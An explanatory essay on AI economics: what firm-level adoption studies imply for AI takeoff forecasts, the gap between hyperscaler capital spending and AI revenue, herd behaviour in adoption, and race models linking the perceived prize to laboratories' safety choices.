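Some people think the evidence from ordinary firms also applies to AI laboratories. Like other work, AI research involves code reviews, slow experiments and managers who have to choose between projects. If AI helps programmers at ordinary firms write more code without completing noticeably more tasks, AI laboratories might run into similar delays. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) quotes a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the gains that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes.

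Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that ordinary jobs and AI research make different demands. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models are less useful at work because they lack basic abilities to learn, and still thinks so, but now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Patel changed position because of AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked, along with evidence such as METR's. The argument does not draw on adoption by ordinary firms.

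A rough calculation suggests how much the evidence from firms should count. Suppose someone thinks a takeoff by 2029 is as likely as not. Small average gains at ordinary firms up to 2025 would be quite likely either way, say 80% likely if no takeoff is coming and 60% likely if one is. Seeing those small gains should then lower the chance of a takeoff from 50% to

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 43%

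The 60% and 80% are invented, and someone who thinks AI research is much like other office work would set them further apart. But a large gap is hard to justify when most of the estimates cover older AI models and firms that do no AI research. Evidence that the gains disappear inside AI labs would matter far more, but METR found the opposite.

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil also expects a slower path, but his argument doesn't rely on firms' disappointing results. In 2025 he argued that AI research needs computing power to run experiments as well as people or machines to think of them, so if the thinking were automated, researchers would soon be waiting for experiments. METR did not find an obvious bottleneck, which is some evidence against this for the coming year but not for the years after. In a November debate described by Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should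 do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Both thought that even a 20% chance justified serious preparation.

Erdil's median date for full automation of work is 2040. A takeoff in AI laboratories would reach the rest of the economy only as firms buy AI, reorganise around it and learn what it can do. Narayanan (2026) takes self-improving AI seriously but argues in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If that is right, the return to AI at ordinary firms will affect how quickly a takeoff raises economic growth, even if it is little help in predicting whether a takeoff will happen.

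## Judging what the evidence says about the AI investment race

Companies are already spending heavily because they expect the growth these forecasts describe. Whether the spending pays off depends on three returns that investors often confuse.

| Who earns the return | What they gain | What they pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | Extra profit from cheaper or better work | AI fees, training, reorganisation |
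| Firms that sell AI | Fees from users | Researchers, computing power, sales staff |
| Firms that build data centres | Rent from AI companies and other customers | Buildings, chips, electricity |

Some of these returns can be positive while others are negative. Suppose an insurer pays an AI company $10 million a year and saves $4 million. The AI company spends $7 million of that on computing power, which costs the data-centre owner $5 million to supply. The insurer loses $6 million, while the AI company makes $3 million and the data-centre owner $2 million. If competition later cuts the fee to $3 million, the insurer gains $1 million, but its suppliers together lose $2 million unless their costs fall too.

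Studies of adopters estimate only the return to using AI. Yu and colleagues note that most S&P 500 companies rent their AI from cloud providers, so their adoption has little to do with capital spending. Even with an accurate estimate of what AI does for an insurer's profit, an investor would still not know whether a data centre is worth building.

### Capital spending and revenue

Capital spending pays for assets that last, such as buildings and chips. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on such assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies have also raised their spending plans for the full year.

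| Planned capital spending for 2026 | As of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

AI companies' revenue has grown quickly too. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. A run rate extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, so it overstates the year's revenue if sales then fall.

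OpenAI's growth has since stalled. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for. The two companies' returns from selling AI also differ. CFi.CN's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial site, reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the third quarter, while OpenAI lost about $1.09 per dollar of revenue. Adjusted figures leave out some costs.

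Data centres' buildings and chips will earn money for several years, and they also serve other customers and the owners' own products, so the $625 billion gap between the $730 billion and the $105 billion is not an annual loss. If the whole $730 billion went on assets that last five years, they would cost $146 billion a year before electricity and staff. But next year's spending will add to that, so the builders need revenue to keep growing. Francis, in *Is there an AI bubble?*, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that sustaining the construction would require an AI market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, when today's uses reach only $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion.

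### Why revenue doesn't measure customers' gains

A supplier that receives $100 has the same revenue whether the purchase gains its customer $300 or nothing. Renewals are better evidence of a gain than first purchases, because the customer has had time to judge the product. But even a well-informed customer may renew only to keep up with rivals. In the earlier example of a 5% cost saving, a firm whose competitors all used AI would earn only $3.40 per unit without it, so it would pay for AI even though the industry was earning no more than before.

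Revenue can also understate what customers gain. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the price of using AI of a given quality falls by about 70% a year, mainly because competitors release new models. A customer whose needs stayed the same would pay $30 next year for what costs $100 today. The supplier's revenue would fall while the customer's return improved. OpenAI's flat revenue therefore doesn't show that AI has stopped helping its customers. Some of them may also have moved to Anthropic.

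Deals between suppliers make revenue even harder to interpret. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends $8 billion of it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $8 billion in sales, although no user of AI has paid anything yet. The AI company may later use the chips to serve paying customers, but for now the sales reflect the chipmaker's own confidence in AI.

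*Should we worry about AI's circular deals?* (Smith, 2025) describes an arrangement like this, in which Nvidia agreed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI and OpenAI committed to using millions of Nvidia's chips. According to Francis's tracker, Nvidia's stakes in its customers were worth $99 billion by July 2026, up from about $7 billion a year before, though some of that increase may come from rising share prices rather than new investment. News reports can also overstate the size of these deals. In July, reports described $600 billion of financing between Nvidia and OpenAI, but the contract they signed in August was a guarantee of $105 billion.

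Adding up revenue along the supply chain counts the same money more than once. If users pay an AI company $100, and it pays a cloud provider $60, which pays a chipmaker $40, the three companies report $200 in revenue between them, although users spent only $100.

### When firms copy one another

A manager who can't measure the return on AI may look at what other firms do. This is reasonable, since other managers may know something useful, but it can lead a whole industry to the wrong decision.

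Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, gives the example of 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. Everyone knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each diner also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Of the 100 tips, 99 favour B, but the one diner with a tip for A chooses first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first had a tip for A, which cancels out the second diner's own tip for B, so the second diner relies on the 51% and goes to A too. The second diner would have chosen A with either tip, so the third diner learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. The same reasoning applies to each later diner, and all 100 end up at A.

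Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, call this an informational cascade. To apply their model to AI, suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is profitable for every firm in an industry and a 50% chance that it is profitable for none. Each manager has a private impression that is right 60% of the time. The managers decide one after another, knowing only their own impression and what earlier firms chose, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced.

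If AI is profitable, the first two firms both adopt it with a probability of 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.48. If it is unprofitable, they do so with a probability of 0.28. A third manager who sees two adopters but has a bad impression of AI calculates

odds that AI is profitable = (0.48 / 0.28) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 1.14

These odds are better than even, so the third firm adopts AI regardless of its manager's own opinion. Every later manager does the same calculation and reaches the same answer, so an industry with 400 adopters provides no more evidence about AI than the first two firms did.

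The chance that the industry ends up making the wrong choice is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

where p is the accuracy of each impression. With p at 0.6, the whole industry makes the wrong choice 37% of the time, either adopting AI that loses money or rejecting AI that would pay. If 100 managers pooled their impressions and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

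A published estimate can start a cascade by itself. If managers trust a study more than their own impressions, even the first firm to decide will follow it. A study that wrongly reported the invented industry's 5-point gap as the return to AI could therefore persuade every firm to adopt, and universal adoption would then seem to confirm the estimate.

Cascades are also fragile, because they rest on little information. In the example, one discouraging public study, no more reliable than a single manager's impression, would lower the third manager's odds to 0.76, and a bad impression of the manager's own would again affect the decision. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible case in a New Mexico village, where a hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety. By 1947, 60% of growers had adopted it, but two years later the share had fallen to 3% despite the higher yield,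 because the villagers disliked the taste.

A pure cascade is less likely among real managers because they can run their own trials and partly see their rivals' profits, and because AI suits some firms better than others. As of December 2026, no study appears to have measured how much AI adoption comes from copying.

### How the prize changes spending and caution

Overestimating AI can do more harm when firms compete for a prize, because it can make them less careful as well as more willing to spend. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

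A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, is what a team loses when a rival succeeds in its place. They first consider teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one of these teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which is worth ε × s × e/μ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and a win is now more likely to end in disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

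s = μ / (e × n)

or when s is 1, if the formula gives a higher number.

To see the effect of the prize, let W be the value of winning and L the value of losing to a rival whose AI works safely. Then e = 1 − L/W.

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model don't choose how much to spend, but a standard contest model can add that choice. Suppose two firms compete for the extra value of winning, W − L, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If both spend x, one more dollar raises a firm's expected winnings by (W − L)/(4x). Each firm spends until that gain falls to one dollar, which happens when x is a quarter of W − L.

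The table applies both formulas to two firms, with μ = 1 and L fixed at $50 billion.

| Believed value of winning | Each firm spends | Enmity e | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12.5 billion | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% |
| $200 billion | $37.5 billion | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| $500 billion | $112.5 billion | 0.90 | 0.56 | 44% |

If winning is worth $100 billion, the firms in the last row overestimate its value by a factor of five, the same factor by which the analyst overestimates the return in the invented industry. Each firm's expected loss is $37.5 billion, even if no disaster happens.

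In this model, firms become less careful only when they think winning has become more valuable *relative to* losing. Doubling both W and L doubles spending but leaves e, and therefore safety, unchanged. Overestimating what AI does for ordinary users mostly makes the whole market look bigger, so it leads more clearly to overspending than to recklessness.

Better measurement can also increase the danger. Armstrong and colleagues find that disaster is least likely when no team knows anyone's capability. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. Ranking the competitors accurately could therefore speed up a race, even though an accurate estimate of the prize could calm it.

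*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to devote to research. When the prize for leading is a quarter of the industry's value, each laboratory devotes 8% and the chance of catastrophe is 49%. These figures rise to 50% and 75% when the prize is half the industry's value, and to 95% and 81% when it is three quarters. Gan chose the middle case as the starting point and fitted the model to it, so the results illustrate the effect of a prize but can't show that real laboratories race because of one.

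A large prize doesn't make a race inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause if their AI is only somewhat ahead of what safety research can handle, but race if it is far ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can favour a moratorium if losing control of AI would harm a country more than winning would benefit it.

### Do rivals' decisions drive the spending?

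Many executives say they invest because they fear falling behind. In IBM's 2025 survey of chief executives, reported by APMdigest, 64% acknowledged that this risk led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Respondents also said that only 25% of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026* reports that 65% of 2,500 chief executives feared they would miss opportunities because they had invested too little.

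Disappointing results don't seem to deter executives from investing in AI. BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026) cites a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which 56% of chief executives had seen no significant benefit from AI. In a January 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, 94% said they would keep investing at least as much as they do now even if AI didn't pay off within a year. BCG also found that Western executives were more likely than others to say they were investing under pressure or to avoid falling behind.

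IBM, Cisco and BCG all sell products or advice to companies that invest in AI, so they benefit if executives feel behind. The IBM question also covered technology in general. Fear of falling behind can be justified by competition, as it is for the firm that would earn $3.40 per unit without AI. These surveys are good evidence that executives think about their rivals, but they don't show how much less executives would spend if their rivals spent less.

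Evidence from investors is mixed. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measured how closely companies' share prices moved with AI in September 2025. Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher later raised capital spending by about 9.6% more. Their boards may have been responding to investors' enthusiasm, but a company that makes equipment for data centres would show the same pattern because its orders were growing. Investors also don't always reward spending. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, reports that Amazon's shares fell in October when its AI spending overshadowed growth in its cloud business.

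An experiment gives more direct evidence of how people respond to a rival. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where unsafe development moved them forward 1.5 steps a round and safe development moved them 1. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent did and when they were behind. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. People playing for small sums may also behave differently from a company's board.

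The evidence on governments is thinner. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, calls for safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. That would be equally consistent with a government that worries about foreign rivals or one that dislikes regulation.

Nobody appears to have measured the whole sequence, in which one company or country misreads an estimate of the return and spends more, and its rivals follow. Economists have modelled each step, and the surveys make some of them plausible, but the claim that bad studies of adopters are driving a race is still a hypothesis.

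### The case for investing before returns appear

Spending without proof of a return can be perfectly rational. Suppose a firm can run an AI pilot for $1 million, with a 20% chance of finding a use worth $8 million. If the pilot fails, the firm stops. Its expected gain is

0.2 × $8 million − $1 million = $0.6 million

so the pilot is worth running even though it will probably fail.

The firm could also wait and learn from its rivals' pilots for free. If arriving late reduces the value of a successful use to $4 million, waiting is worth 0.2 × $4 million = $0.8 million, which is more than going first is worth. If arriving late reduces it to $2 million, waiting is worth only $0.4 million and the firm should run its own pilot. The argument for investing early therefore depends on how much a delay costs and on the size of the return. A firm that expects $8 million from a use worth only $4 million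 will run a pilot with an expected loss of $0.2 million.

This argument works best for spending that a firm can stop. According to Francis, Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power, and about half is due before the end of 2030. A company that has to pay regardless of demand has given up much of the flexibility that makes an early pilot attractive.

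The largest investors may not be relying on studies of adopters. Carollo and colleagues attribute the boom in data centres to current and expected demand for AI services. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also calls future demand the key variable for AI companies, and warns that they could lose users to competitors if they build too little and lose money if they build too much. A company that expects AI to do most office work by 2030 has little reason to care how chatbots affected Danish firms in 2024. Its spending would depend on forecasts of what AI will be able to do, so correcting the adoption studies might barely change it.

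Economists also disagree about whether competition makes AI companies invest too much. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) argues that it does, because companies spend to stay ahead of one another. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* estimates that they invest too little, under its assumptions about demand and pricing. Companies have a reason to overinvest because a new model takes business from rivals, but the paper estimates that this effect is smaller than the benefits customers get without paying for them, which companies don't count when deciding how much to invest.

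### Preparing too little

People can misread weak early results as proof that AI doesn't work just as easily as they can mistake selection for a return. In the invented industry, where the true return is 1 point, a study with a standard error of 3 points would find no significant effect about 94% of the time. Suppose the other 600 firms took that result to mean AI has no effect and didn't adopt it. If AI would have helped them as much as it helped the adopters, a firm with $50 million in revenue would give up $500,000 a year.

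Cascades can spread this error too, since managers who see others reject AI may ignore their own good impressions of it. Iowa farmers planted hybrid corn an average of nine years after first hearing of it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a cascade of rejection may explain the delay.

Governments often lose more by waiting than firms do, because a government can't quickly build a retraining system or a team of AI safety inspectors once it finds it needs them. Carollo and colleagues think most of the transition to AI still lies ahead.

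Preparation can also be worthwhile at low probabilities. Suppose it costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if AI caused a severe disruption. It is then worth paying for if the chance of disruption is above 5%. Disappointing studies of adopters might reasonably lower a government's estimate from 30% to 20%, but that wouldn't change the decision.

A government can take AI seriously without joining a race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take fewer risks when they lose less from a rival's success, so agreements to share the benefits of AI would make a disaster less likely. If only one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, the risk falls by only 27% as much as it would under a rule binding all three. Such a rule would take time to negotiate, so a government that waits for clear results from ordinary firms may start too late.
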